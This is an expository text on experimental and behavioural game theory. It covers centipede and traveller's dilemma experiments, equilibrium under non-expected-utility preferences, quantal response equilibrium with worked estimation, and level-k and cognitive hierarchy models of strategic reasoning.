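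In the cheap version, participants preferred to pass whatever happened next in 44% of the situations Healy examined, compared with 9% in the other two versions. Participants with this preference passed 90% of the time when they had the move in the cheap version. Many of the others expected this and passed too, and in the final round nobody took before the fourth move. In the costly version, more than two thirds of final-round games ended within two moves, and when the winner took nearly everything, 68% ended at the first. So the equilibrium predicts play well when few players have a reason to be generous.

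The measurements also show considerable error. Even in the cheap version, only 58% of people's complete plans were the best available given their own stated preferences and beliefs.

Concern for others can't be the whole explanation, because people also miss the equilibrium when passing doesn't increase the total payoff, as Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey (1996) found in *An Experimental Study of Constant-Sum Centipede Games*. García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Non-equilibrium play in centipede games*, studied how people first play many different centipede games and concluded that no one model fits everybody. Level-k reasoning explained some people's choices and payoff-sensitive errors explained others, while models of social preferences added very little.

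Healy asked people what they preferred, whereas García-Pola and colleagues inferred their preferences from choices. Choices alone make it hard to distinguish a player who expects generosity from one who reasons only a step or two ahead, because the two behave much alike. Healy's results therefore seem the better evidence that preferences matter, at least in games where players give up little by being generous.

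### Equilibrium without expected utility

Probability weighting makes no difference to the best replies in some games. Suppose that a player can receive only two payoffs, such as winning or losing a prize. Every strategy then amounts to some chance q of the better payoff. An expected-utility player values it at

U(worse) + q[U(better) − U(worse)]

and a player with a weighting function w, if both payoffs are gains, values it at

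v(worse) + w(q)[v(better) − v(worse)].

Both expressions increase with q, so both players choose the strategy with the highest q. So does anyone else who prefers a higher chance of the better payoff, whatever their attitude to risk. If all players have this preference, the game has the same Nash equilibria as it would under expected utility, and departures from equilibrium must have some other cause.

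With three or more payoffs, a player must trade off chances of different prizes, and the equivalence fails. In *Equilibrium without Independence* (1990), Vincent Crawford showed that a game may then have no Nash equilibrium. An expected-utility player who finds two actions equally good is willing to randomise between them, because the value of a mix is the average of the values of its parts. A player whose preferences violate the independence axiom may prefer either action to any mix of the two.

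Suppose Rowena and Colin play the following game. Rowena's payoffs, listed first, are already values on her value function, so we need to consider only how she treats probabilities.

| | Colin: left | Colin: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: risky** | 100, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Rowena: safe** | 40, 1 | 40, 0 |

No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. If Rowena plays risky, Colin goes right, so she should play safe. But then Colin goes left, so she should play risky. Under expected utility, the game has one equilibrium, in which Rowena plays risky half the time and Colin goes left 40% of the time.

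If Rowena follows cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 weighting curve, she gives a 46% chance a weight of 0.40, so the two actions are equally good to her when Colin goes left 46% of the time. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, she gets 100 with probability 23%, 40 with probability 50% and nothing with probability 27%. The weight on the 100 is w(0.23) = 0.279, and the weight on the 40 is w(0.73) − w(0.23) = 0.275. The coin toss is worth 27.9 + 11.0 = 38.9, less than the 40 that either action is worth on its own, because it makes 40 a middle outcome and the curve gives middle outcomes little weight.

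Colin has only two payoffs, so he is willing to randomise only if Rowena plays risky exactly half the time. But however often he goes left, she prefers one of her two actions to that even mix. If she plays risky more than half the time, he always goes right, and her best response is to play safe. If she plays risky less than half the time, he always goes left, and her best response is to play risky. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium.

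Crawford's remedy was to treat the probabilities as beliefs, much as Aumann and Brandenburger did. In this equilibrium in beliefs, the 50% describes Colin's uncertainty about Rowena's choice, and the 46% describes her uncertainty about his. Every action that a player considers possible must be a best reply for the person taking it. Crawford showed that such an equilibrium exists even when players dislike randomising. Its predictions can also differ from those of expected utility. In a large group of people like Colin, 46% would go left, compared with the 40% that expected utility predicts.

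Later work has applied to prospect theory the distinction between randomising on purpose and merely being hard to predict. Soham Phade and Venkat Anantharam proved that players with cumulative prospect theory preferences always assign a mixture a value between those of its parts only if they are expected-utility players. The distinction therefore matters for everyone else the theory describes. Phade and Anantharam define several kinds of equilibrium, depending on whether players randomise on purpose or are merely hard to predict, and work out which kinds always exist.

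Lars Metzger and Marc Oliver Rieger studied dominated strategies in games between prospect-theory players. Suppose one action pays 100 if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise, another pays the reverse, and a third always pays 45, with the payoffs again given as values. Tossing a coin between the first two is worth 50 on average whatever the opponent does, so no expected-utility player would choose the certain 45. But the 1992 curve weights an even chance at only 0.42, so a player who thinks left and right are equally likely values the coin toss at 42 and prefers the 45.

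It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Nash equilibria still exist if people like to randomise, and McGranaghan and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a mix of a sure sum and a gamble to either alone. Rowena dislikes the coin toss because an outcome's rank affects the weight she gives it, but Bernheim and Sprenger found no sign of this effect. Both experiments offered gambles rather than games, though, and people may feel differently about tossing a coin to decide what to do.

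### What repetition changes

Repeating a game with the same partner turns it into a different game. In 1950 Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two people play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times and saw a fair amount of cooperation. Goeree and Holt recount that Nash objected to this as a test of his theory, because the players were playing "one large multi-move game" in which they could reward and punish each other. Experimenters who want to study learning therefore usually give each player a new partner every round.

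Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt studied the traveller's dilemma in 1999. Claims ranged from 80 to 200 cents, and different groups faced different penalties. The equilibrium claim was 80 cents whatever the penalty. The table gives average claims in the last three rounds.

| Penalty R (cents) | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim (cents) | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

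With large penalties, people ended up very close to equilibrium. With a penalty of 5, the average claim started at about 180 and rose to 196 by the fifth round, so people moved further from equilibrium as they gained experience. A model in which players learn from others' past claims, but still make payoff-sensitive errors, fits these changes well. Feedback can correct wrong beliefs, but it gives people little reason to stop making mistakes that cost a few cents.

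In the centipede game, experience brings some people closer to equilibrium. Ho and Su report that 28% of McKelvey and Palfrey's four-move games ended within two moves in the first round, and 58% did in the last. Caltech students moved towards equilibrium after a couple of rounds, while students at a nearby community college changed little. Cox and James (2015) repeated the game over ten rounds in *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* and also saw play move towards equilibrium.

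Experience does much less to change what people want. In 1991 Alvin Roth, Vesna Prasnikar, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Shmuel Zamir had people in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo play ten rounds of the ultimatum game with changing partners. At the end, the most common offers were still between 40% and 50% of the money. In another game, nine proposers competed to have a single responder accept their offer, and within a few rounds the responder was getting almost everything. Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for both results. A proposer who dislikes inequality can't prevent it when another proposer will offer more, and would rather win with a very high offer than get nothing.

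## Quantal response equilibrium

When some people claim too much in the traveller's dilemma, high claims become better replies for everyone else. A model of noisy play therefore has to let players respond to one another's errors. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) replaced the best responses of Nash equilibrium with the logit choice rule, under which people choose better options more often but not always. Each player's choice probabilities depend on the expected payoffs of the actions, which depend on the other players' probabilities. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player's probabilities are logit responses to those of the others, so players make errors but correctly expect how often others will make them.

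### The equations for two players

Suppose Rowena chooses Top with probability p and Colin chooses Left with probability q. Let A(q) be how much more Rowena expects to earn from Top than from Bottom, and B(p) how much more Colin expects from Left than from Right. The equilibrium is a pair of probabilities that solves

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λA(q)))

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−λB(p)))

where λ is the sensitivity parameter. If Rowena gets a from Top and c from Bottom when Colin goes Left, and b and d when he goes Right, then A(q) = q(a − c) + (1 − q)(b − d), and B(p) has the same form. A solution always exists, by the fixed-point theorem that Nash used, because the right-hand sides change continuously with p and q.

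At λ = 0 both probabilities are one half, whatever the payoffs. As λ grows, the probability of any action that remains worse than another by a fixed amount falls towards zero, so the solutions can only approach a Nash equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey also proved that in almost every game the logit version selects one Nash equilibrium. In the game where Rowena and Colin try to meet, meeting at the café gives each of them 2 and meeting at the station gives each of them 1. If each is equally likely to go to either place, the café has the higher expected payoff. At λ = 1 each goes there 80% of the time, and this probability rises towards 100% as λ grows. At high λ the equations also have a solution near the station, but no continuous path from λ = 0 leads to it.

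### Raising one player's payoff

In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Goeree and Holt had students play three versions once each, with 25 people in each role. The payoffs below are in cents, with the row player's first, and X was 80, 320 or 44.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | X, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

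In a Nash equilibrium, row players must choose Top half the time, because column players are indifferent only at that rate. Changing X doesn't change the column players' payoffs, so it should not affect how often row players choose Top. But 48% of row players chose Top when X was 80, 96% when it was 320 and 8% when it was 44.

Quantal response equilibrium predicts shifts in these directions. Let p be the probability that row players choose Top and q the probability that column players choose Left. In dollars, Top is worth A(q) = Xq − 0.4 more than Bottom, and Left is worth B(p) = 0.4 − 0.8p more than Right. If X is $3.20 and row players choose Top half the time, column players are indifferent and choose Left half the time. Top is then worth $1.20 more than Bottom, so in equilibrium row players must choose Top more than half the time. At λ = 5, the equilibrium is p = 0.82 and q = 0.22. Top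 is then worth 30 cents more than Bottom, and 1/(1 + e^(−5 × 0.30)) is 0.82. Left is worth 25 cents less than Right, and 1/(1 + e^(5 × 0.25)) is 0.22.

| | Top, X = $3.20 | Left, X = $3.20 | Top, X = $0.44 | Left, X = $0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| λ = 1 | 74% | 45% | 46% | 51% |
| λ = 3 | 85% | 30% | 39% | 57% |
| λ = 5 | 82% | 22% | 36% | 64% |
| λ = 10 | 71% | 15% | 35% | 77% |
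| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 12.5% | 50% | 91% |
| Students | 96% | 16% | 8% | 80% |

The model predicts the direction correctly but not the size. For any value of λ, the predicted share of Top is at most 85% in the $3.20 game and at least 34% in the 44-cent game.

Earlier experiments with repeated play of similar games also found that people favour the action with their own highest payoff, though less strongly. *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (2023) reports an exception. Students at Tsinghua University played versions of the $3.20 and 44-cent games for 50 rounds with changing partners. Row players chose Top 53% of the time in the $3.20 version and 40% in the 44-cent version. To fit the $3.20 results, the researchers had to assume that players disliked a dollar for their opponent 1.2 times as much as they liked one for themselves, which is hard to believe.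 About a third of the students had taken a course in game theory, and these students played closer to equilibrium as row players.

### Estimating sensitivity

Nobody can observe λ, so researchers choose the value under which the choices people made were most probable. In the $3.20 game, 24 of the 25 row players chose Top and 4 of the 25 column players chose Left. For each λ, one solves the equations for p and q and calculates the log-likelihood

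ln L(λ) = 24 ln p + ln(1 − p) + 4 ln q + 21 ln(1 − q)

The log-likelihood is −34.7 at λ = 0, −18.2 at λ = 3 and −20.3 at λ = 10. Its maximum is −17.7, at a λ of about 4.3. The same calculation for the 44-cent game gives a λ of about 10. With so few choices, the data cannot rule out a common value of about 6, but estimates from larger data sets also vary.

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to an experiment by Jack Ochs in which pairs played an asymmetric matching pennies game over many periods. In the Nash equilibrium, row players choose Top 50% of the time and column players choose Left 20% of the time. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, reproduced the estimates and compared them with those from a quicker method, which calculates what each action would have earned against the opponents' actual choices and then fits the logit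 rule as if each player faced a separate decision.

| Periods | Top | Left | λ, solving for equilibrium | λ, quicker method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | infinite | 0 |

Estimates of λ depend on the method as well as on the players, and in the last four periods two methods give opposite results. Row players chose Top less than half the time, although it would have earned them more than Bottom. Given those choices, column players would have earned slightly more from Left, but they mostly chose Right. Treated as separate decisions, these choices show no sensitivity to payoffs, which implies random choice. The other method solves for equilibrium by choosing the best-fitting point on a curve that ends at the Nash equilibrium. Play was close to that equilibrium,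 so this method implies perfect optimisation.

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, note that researchers typically estimate a new λ for each version of a game. One set of errors accounted for the effect of the penalty in the traveller's dilemma, but Camerer, Ho and Chong found that a fixed λ predicted play badly across a wider range of games. If λ has to be estimated for each game, the model describes games people have already played much better than it predicts new ones.

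### Whether the model can fail

Haile and colleagues also raised a more basic objection, proving that McKelvey and Palfrey's general model can match any pattern of choices in any single game. The model adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and assumes that people take the action with the highest total. The logit rule follows if the errors are independent and all come from one particular bell-shaped distribution, but the general definition allows many other distributions, which is why it can fit any pattern.

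*Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) uses a choice between $1 and $2 to show that payoff errors averaging zero can make a person usually choose the smaller amount. Suppose the $2 has no error, while the error on the $1 is +$2 with probability 90% and −$18 with probability 10%. The person then takes the $1 nine times out of ten. This can also happen when both errors have the same distribution, if they can be correlated. Let the error on the $2 be equally likely to fall anywhere between −$10 and $10, and let the error on the $1 be $2 higher, except that values above $10 wrap round to the bottom of the range. Both errors have the same distribution, and the person still takes the $1 nine times out of ten. In a game, a researcher can calculate each player's expected payoffs from the observed choices and then construct errors like these for each player in turn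 to reproduce those choices.

The theorem does not apply to the logit version, which has only one free parameter, but a good fit can mean little there too. In one game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, each player has three actions, and the model gives one of them almost no probability once λ is moderately high. The model then has one parameter to match the split between the other two.

In reply to an early draft of the objection, Goeree and colleagues dropped the errors and placed conditions directly on how choice probabilities depend on expected payoffs:

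1. Every action has some chance of being chosen.
2. The probabilities change smoothly with the expected payoffs.
3. Raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, raises its probability.
4. An action with a higher expected payoff is more probable than one with a lower expected payoff.

They call an equilibrium that meets these conditions a regular quantal response equilibrium. In the $3.20 game, the fourth condition means that Top is more likely than Bottom exactly when the probability of Left is above 12.5%, and that Left is less likely than Right exactly when the probability of Top is above 50%. Both hold only if Top is above 50% and Left is between 12.5% and 50%, which excludes 81% of the possible combinations of the two probabilities. The choices of Goeree and Holt's students fall within the permitted region, as do those of the Tsinghua students, with 53% Top and 27% Left.

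The conditions also imply that row players choose Top more often when X rises, whatever the exact choice rule. If they did not, column players would choose Left at least as often as before, so Top's expected payoff would rise relative to Bottom's. By the third condition, row players would then choose Top more often, which is a contradiction.

Regularity does not specify the form of the noise. For example, the probability of an action could be proportional to its payoff raised to some power, so that multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Goeree and colleagues note that rules of this kind fit better when stakes range from several dollars to several hundred. Regularity does exclude some plausible kinds of noise. If three options are worth 1, 2 and 3 and people make large errors only in judging the first, they will choose it about a quarter of the time and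 almost never choose the second, although the second is better.

Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare games. If the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change, people must choose Top at least as often in a game where its advantage over Bottom is larger. With more than two actions, the actions are ranked by how much their expected payoffs rose from one game to the other, and the combined probability of the top-ranked actions must not fall, however many of them are counted. Goeree and Holt's three games pass this test. The advantages in the table are in cents and are calculated from the actual choices of players in the other role.

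| Game | Top's advantage | Chose Top | Left's advantage | Chose Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 320 | 11.2 | 96% | −36.8 | 16% |
| X = 80 | −1.6 | 48% | 1.6 | 48% |
| X = 44 | −4.8 | 8% | 33.6 | 80% |

In both roles, the larger an action's advantage, the more people chose it.

### Noisy choice with wrong beliefs

The logit version probably predicts too small a shift because the row players misjudged the column players. In the same table, row players went from 8% to 96% Top as its expected advantage over Bottom rose by 16 cents, while column players went from 16% to 80% Left as its expected advantage over Right rose by 70 cents. Under the logit rule, the row players' λ would have to be 28 in the $3.20 game and 51 in the 44-cent game, against 4.5 and 4.1 for the column players. Goeree and Holt assigned the roles at random, so the row players are unlikely to have been so much more sensitive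 to payoffs. A row player who expected Left half the time would have thought Top was worth $1.20 more than Bottom in the $3.20 game, when it was worth 11 cents more.

Goeree and Holt propose a model of such misjudgments called noisy introspection. You respond with some error to a guess about your opponent, which is itself a noisier response to your guess about what the opponent expects of you, and so on:

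choice = φ₁(φ₂(φ₃(…)))

Here φ₁ is the logit response with sensitivity λ₁, φ₂ is the logit response with a lower sensitivity λ₂, and so on, with the sensitivities falling towards zero. Distant steps are almost pure noise, so the starting guess doesn't matter, and the model makes a single prediction even in games with several Nash equilibria. If the sensitivity were the same at every step and the process converged, the result would be a quantal response equilibrium.

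From 37 simple matrix games, Goeree and Holt estimated that noise grows by a factor of 4.1 at each step. With that figure and λ₁ = 5, the model predicts that row players in the $3.20 game expect Left 48% of the time and choose Top more than 99% of the time, while column players expect Top 81% of the time and choose Left 22% of the time. With λ₁ = 13 in the 44-cent game, it predicts 10% Top and 81% Left, and Goeree and Holt observed 8% and 80%. Allowing wrong beliefs therefore accounts for the extreme choices, but the sensitivity still has to be adjusted between games, because λ₁ = 5 predicts only 29% Top and 55% Left in the 44-cent game.

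Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that players' beliefs are correct. In truncated quantal response equilibrium, players underestimate how sensitive others are to payoffs, and *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) reports evidence of such beliefs in some games. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) treat both choices and beliefs as random. They asked people to state their beliefs in a family of games with varied payoffs, which let them measure separately how beliefs respond to opponents' play and how choices respond to beliefs.

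*M Equilibrium* (Goeree and Louis, 2018) assumes much less than regular quantal response equilibrium. Players choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often, given their beliefs. The beliefs can be wrong, provided that players rank the actions in the same order as they would with correct beliefs. In the $3.20 game, Top is the better action for row players, and they will think so if they expect Left with any probability above 12.5%. They can therefore mistakenly expect Left half the time. The permitted choices are the same as in regular quantal response equilibrium, with Top above 50% and Left between 12.5% and 50%.

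The evidence on beliefs favours this weaker assumption. Goeree and Louis's survey of experiments finds that people's stated beliefs predict their opponents' choices better than chance but are generally not correct, even after repeated play. In games where each player has three actions, typically 45% to 75% of choices are best responses to the chooser's own stated beliefs, and mistakes that reduce the chooser's payoff more are rarer. Goeree and Louis also ran five variants of matching pennies. Nash equilibrium, quantal response equilibrium and level-k reasoning each predict the same behaviour in all five, but play and stated beliefs differed across variants.

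M equilibrium allows for such differences because it predicts a region rather than a point. The region is small in larger games. Three actions can be ranked in six ways, so with three players there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings, and each M equilibrium covers less than half a percent of the possible choice probabilities. In a two-by-two game the region is much larger, and the theory cannot predict whether 55% or 96% of row players will choose Top.

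## Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

Level-k models attribute players' mistakes to their beliefs. Each player reasons about the others for a limited number of steps, then chooses the best response to what they expect the others to do. The idea became popular because of a game in which players choose numbers and each extra step of reasoning leads to a different choice.

### The guessing game

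In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to name a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to two thirds of the group's average won a prize. The average can't be above 100, so nobody has a good reason to name a number above 66.7. If everyone sees this, the average can't be above 66.7, so nobody should name a number above 44.4. After k such steps the limit is 100 × (2/3)^k, which falls towards zero as k grows. In the only Nash equilibrium, everyone names 0.

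Nobody in Nagel's groups guessed the equilibrium, 0, in the first round. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) report in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* that her participants' average guess was 37.2 and the most common was 25. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) note in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* that the guesses clustered near 50 × 2/3 = 33.3 and 50 × (2/3)² = 22.2. When Nagel changed the target to half the average, the clusters shifted accordingly. Random errors around the equilibrium would not produce this pattern.

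When the same group plays repeatedly and learns the result of each round, the average moves close to 0. Nagel found that people took about the same number of reasoning steps in every round, but started from the previous round's average instead of 50. Someone who expects another average of 37 names 24.7, and someone who expects everyone else to think that way names 16.4. Guesses therefore fall every round even if nobody works out the equilibrium.

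### The level-k model

A level-0 player follows a simple rule, usually picking each option with equal probability. A level-1 player believes everyone else is level 0 and best-responds to that. A level-2 player believes everyone else is level 1, and so on. In Nagel's game, level-0 players average 50, so level 1 names 33.3, level 2 names 22.2 and level 3 names 14.8. Players above level 0 understand the game and maximise their payoffs given their beliefs, so their only mistake is in their beliefs about other players. Level-0 players may exist only in the beliefs of level-1 players.

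The bunches in Nagel's data also fit a different kind of reasoning. Suppose a player rules out guesses above 66.7, because nobody sensible would make them, and considers the remaining guesses equally likely. The player then expects an average of 33.3, so the best guess is 22.2, the same as a level-2 player's.

### A mixture of lower levels

It seems odd that a level-3 player, who can imagine level-2 reasoning, should believe that everybody does exactly that. In Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, players at level k think that the others are a mixture of all the levels below k. They know the relative shares of those levels, but wrongly believe that nobody else thinks as far ahead as they do. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

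f(k) = e^(−τ)τ^k / k!

Here τ is the average number of steps. The share of players at level k is τ/k times the share at level k − 1, so high levels quickly become rare, as one would expect if each further step puts more strain on memory. In four of five datasets, this one-parameter formula fitted almost as well as estimating the share of each level separately.

With τ = 1.5, there are 1.5 times as many level-1 as level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects 40% of the others to be level 0 and 60% to be level 1. The expected average is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40, and the best guess is two thirds of that, or 26.7.

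| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

In the cognitive hierarchy model, the average guess is 33.5, so the winning number is 22.3. Higher-level players guess closer to it because their beliefs are more accurate. In the level-k model, beliefs become less accurate at higher levels, and a level-4 player guesses much too low. Nagel's data don't clearly favour either model, since the most common guess, 25, lies between the models' predictions for level 2.

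Market entry games separate the two models better. Suppose many players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for a share d of them. Entrants earn 1 if there is room for all of them and 0 otherwise, and players who stay out earn 0.5. Level-0 players enter half the time, so level-1 players enter only if d is above one half. In the level-k model, each further level does the opposite of the one below, so the predicted entry rate is the same for every d below one half. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 enter if the share of lower-level players entering is below d, so the predicted entry rate rises with d. If τ is 1.5, the predicted rates are 11%, 36%, 64% and 89% when there is room for 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%.

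Real entry rates follow much the same pattern, rising steadily with d even on people's first attempt, which Kahneman said "looks like magic". But too many people enter small markets and too few enter large ones. The model therefore explains why play is close to equilibrium in some games and far from it in others.

The cognitive hierarchy model also explains why larger groups find it harder to cooperate. Suppose each player can take a safe 0.4 or try for a joint project that pays 1 if everyone joins and 0 otherwise. In a pair, a level-1 player thinks the other person will join with probability 50%, so joining is worthwhile. In a group of three, the player thinks both others will join with probability only 25%, so the safe 0.4 is better. With τ = 1.5, the model predicts that 89% of people join in pairs and only 11% in groups of three. Experimenters have found that larger groups more often end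 up with the safe, worse outcome.

Across 24 sets of guesses in games like Nagel's, estimates of τ had a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. Across 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and half the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. Camerer and colleagues suggest using 1.5 to predict new games. The model fitted every set of data better than Nash equilibrium did, though a few games gave estimates of zero or above ten.

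The cognitive hierarchy model fails in a two-person version of the guessing game. Two thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so the lower guess wins and naming 0 is never worse than naming anything else. The model therefore predicts that everyone above level 0 will name 0, which is 78% of people if τ is 1.5. But 24 students at Pasadena City College named 54 on average, and their most common guess was 50. Among 24 Caltech students, the average was 22 and the most common guess was 0. People who name 50 have misunderstood the game itself, since no belief about the other player makes 50 a better guess than 0.

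### What people look up

One guess in one game says little about how a person reasons. Costa-Gomes and Crawford therefore had 88 students play 16 different two-person guessing games without feedback. Each player had a target and a range of allowed guesses, and earned more the closer the guess was to the target times the partner's guess. In one game, you can guess from 100 to 500 with a target of 1.5, and your partner can guess from 100 to 900 with a target of 0.5. The types then guess as follows:

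- **Level 1** expects the partner to average 500, so the ideal guess is 750, which the range cuts to 500.
- **Level 2** expects a level-1 partner to take half of your average of 300, which is 150, and so guesses 225.
- **Level 3** expects a level-2 partner to take half of 500, which is 250, and so guesses 375.
- **Equilibrium** players guess 150, because the partner's equilibrium guess is 100.

Of the 88 students, 43 guessed exactly the number predicted for one type in at least seven of the 16 games, although they could choose from hundreds of numbers each time. Twenty matched level 1, 12 level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium. None clearly followed the alternative rule of eliminating bad guesses and treating the rest as equally likely. That rule leads to a different guess from level 2 in 13 of the games.

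To see the ranges and targets, 71 of the students had to open boxes on a screen one at a time. Level-1 players need only their partner's range and their own target. Level-2 players must also open their own range and their partner's target, to work out what a level-1 partner would do. Using both guesses and look-ups, Costa-Gomes and Crawford could reliably classify 55 of the 88 students: 29 as level 1, 14 as level 2, 10 as equilibrium players, one as level 3, and one as a player who predicts others' actual play.

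Look-ups alone are a weaker guide to a student's type than guesses. Of the 43 students whose guesses revealed a type, 35 had recorded look-ups, and the look-ups alone pointed to the same type for only 16 of those 35. The data also can't distinguish the level-k model from the cognitive hierarchy model, because both predict the same level-2 guesses in these games.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In a Swedish lottery, players picked a positive whole number, and the lowest number that only one person had picked won. According to *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games*, players at first chose very low and very high numbers too often. A cognitive hierarchy model can account for both patterns. Level-0 players spread their choices over the whole range, including the high numbers, and level-1 players respond by choosing 1, which is the best choice if everyone else picks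 at random.

The published version, *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), reports that play moved surprisingly close to equilibrium over time and that a cognitive hierarchy model can explain some of the departures. This is modest support for the model, because Östling and colleagues fitted it to choices people had already made and had to include noisy best responses.

### Whether people keep their level

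If a level measures how deeply someone thinks, a person's level in one game should help to predict their play in another. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested this with four games in which players gain by slightly undercutting each other, and six of Costa-Gomes and Crawford's guessing games. People's levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games but not at all across the guessing games. Only 27% of people had the same estimated level in both families of games, and levels in the two families were uncorrelated. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help to predict which would have the higher level in the other.

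The overall distribution of levels was similar to that in earlier studies, so a model can describe a population well without describing each person well. Some earlier results were more encouraging. In 22 games that Juin-Kuan Chong, Camerer and Ho studied in 2005, people's average level in the first half of the games explained 37% of the variation in their level in the second half, though the games were all of one kind.

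Georganas and colleagues' participants also matched the exact level-k guesses much less often than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's did, probably because Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave longer instructions and dismissed anyone who failed a test on working out best responses. Georganas and colleagues changed the payoffs in one guessing game so that one guess was best whatever the partner did. Few people chose it, and play hardly changed. The players who didn't choose it can't have been best-responding to any belief about their partner's guess, so level-k reasoning may be one of several rules of thumb that people use when a game or its instructions suggest it.

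### Ability or beliefs

A low guess in Nagel's game may come from deep thinking or from a high opinion of the other players' reasoning. Someone who fully understands the game but expects everyone else to guess at random should guess 33.3, just like someone who can manage only one step of reasoning. The table shows average guesses from Camerer and colleagues' collection, with the value of τ that fits each group.

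| Group | People | Average guess | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game theorists | 136 | 19.1 | 3.7 |
| Newspaper readers | 7,884 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Caltech students | 42 | 23.0 | 3.0 |
| Portfolio managers | 26 | 24.3 | 2.8 |
| US high school students | 52 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| 80-year-olds | 33 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| Chief executives | 20 | 37.9 | 1.0 |

People with more training guessed lower, but they mostly played against each other, so they also had reason to expect better opponents. Other evidence suggests that effort matters. In a version of the game with an equilibrium of 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 a round roughly doubled τ, the average number of steps of reasoning. Asking people what they expect others to do sometimes raises the number of steps too.

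Costa-Gomes and Crawford trained another group of students to use a particular rule and paid them to apply it against a computer. A large majority could find the equilibrium guesses, so inability alone can't explain why so few people in the main experiment made them. But the training may have taught a method that people would not have found on their own.

Fixing people's beliefs about their opponent gives a cleaner test. When people play against computers they know are fully rational, they reason more steps ahead than they do against other people, and their levels are stable across games. This suggests that people have a fairly constant capacity for strategic reasoning, and that much of the variation in their levels comes from changing expectations about others. Georganas and colleagues told participants when they faced the person with the best or the worst score on a set of reasoning quizzes.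 Some changed their play against the stronger opponent, but neither their own quiz scores nor their levels predicted who would.

Their quizzes mostly failed to predict levels, whereas several other studies have found that people with higher cognitive ability reason at higher levels. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games*, add evidence from choices and stated beliefs. In their experiment, 394 students played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Before each game, they chose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as always defecting, or cooperating until the other player defects. In the first and last games, they also stated how likely they thought others were to choose each strategy.

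Beliefs matter here because two people can defect for different reasons. A level-1 player may defect because they think others are choosing at random, and a level-2 player because they think others are likely to defect. Students who did better on a test of abstract reasoning were more likely to be level 2 than level 1, and students in general moved towards level 2 with experience. Gill and Rosokha set the margin of error to maximise the share of students who fitted exactly one level, so that share is weak evidence on whether the model is right, but their main results also held with other margins.

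### What level 0 does

Every higher level builds on level 0, so a wrong assumption about level 0 makes all the other predictions wrong. Random choice is a convenient default, which Camerer and colleagues call a placeholder, but in some games it gives the same prediction as equilibrium. Suppose one player hides a prize in one of four boxes in a row, labelled A, B, A and A, and another opens one box to look for it. In equilibrium, both choose each box 25% of the time. If level 0 chooses at random, every box is equally good for level 1, and so for all higher levels, and the model also predicts 25% each.

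Real hiders and seekers both favour the third box, the A in the middle. Seekers favour it even more than hiders do, so seekers win more often than in equilibrium. Crawford and Nagore Iriberri showed in 2007 that a level-k model can explain this if level-0 players are drawn to boxes that stand out. The explanation depends heavily on that assumption. If researchers can choose a new level-0 rule for every game, they can fit the model to many results it would not have predicted.

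Researchers usually call level-0 players "non-strategic", meaning that they don't think about what others will do, but they long had no precise test for which rules qualify. Wright and Leyton-Brown proposed one in 2020. It starts with what they call elementary rules, which work in two steps:

1. Replace the payoffs in each cell of the game's table with a single number, using the same formula for every cell.
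2. Choose an action using only those numbers.

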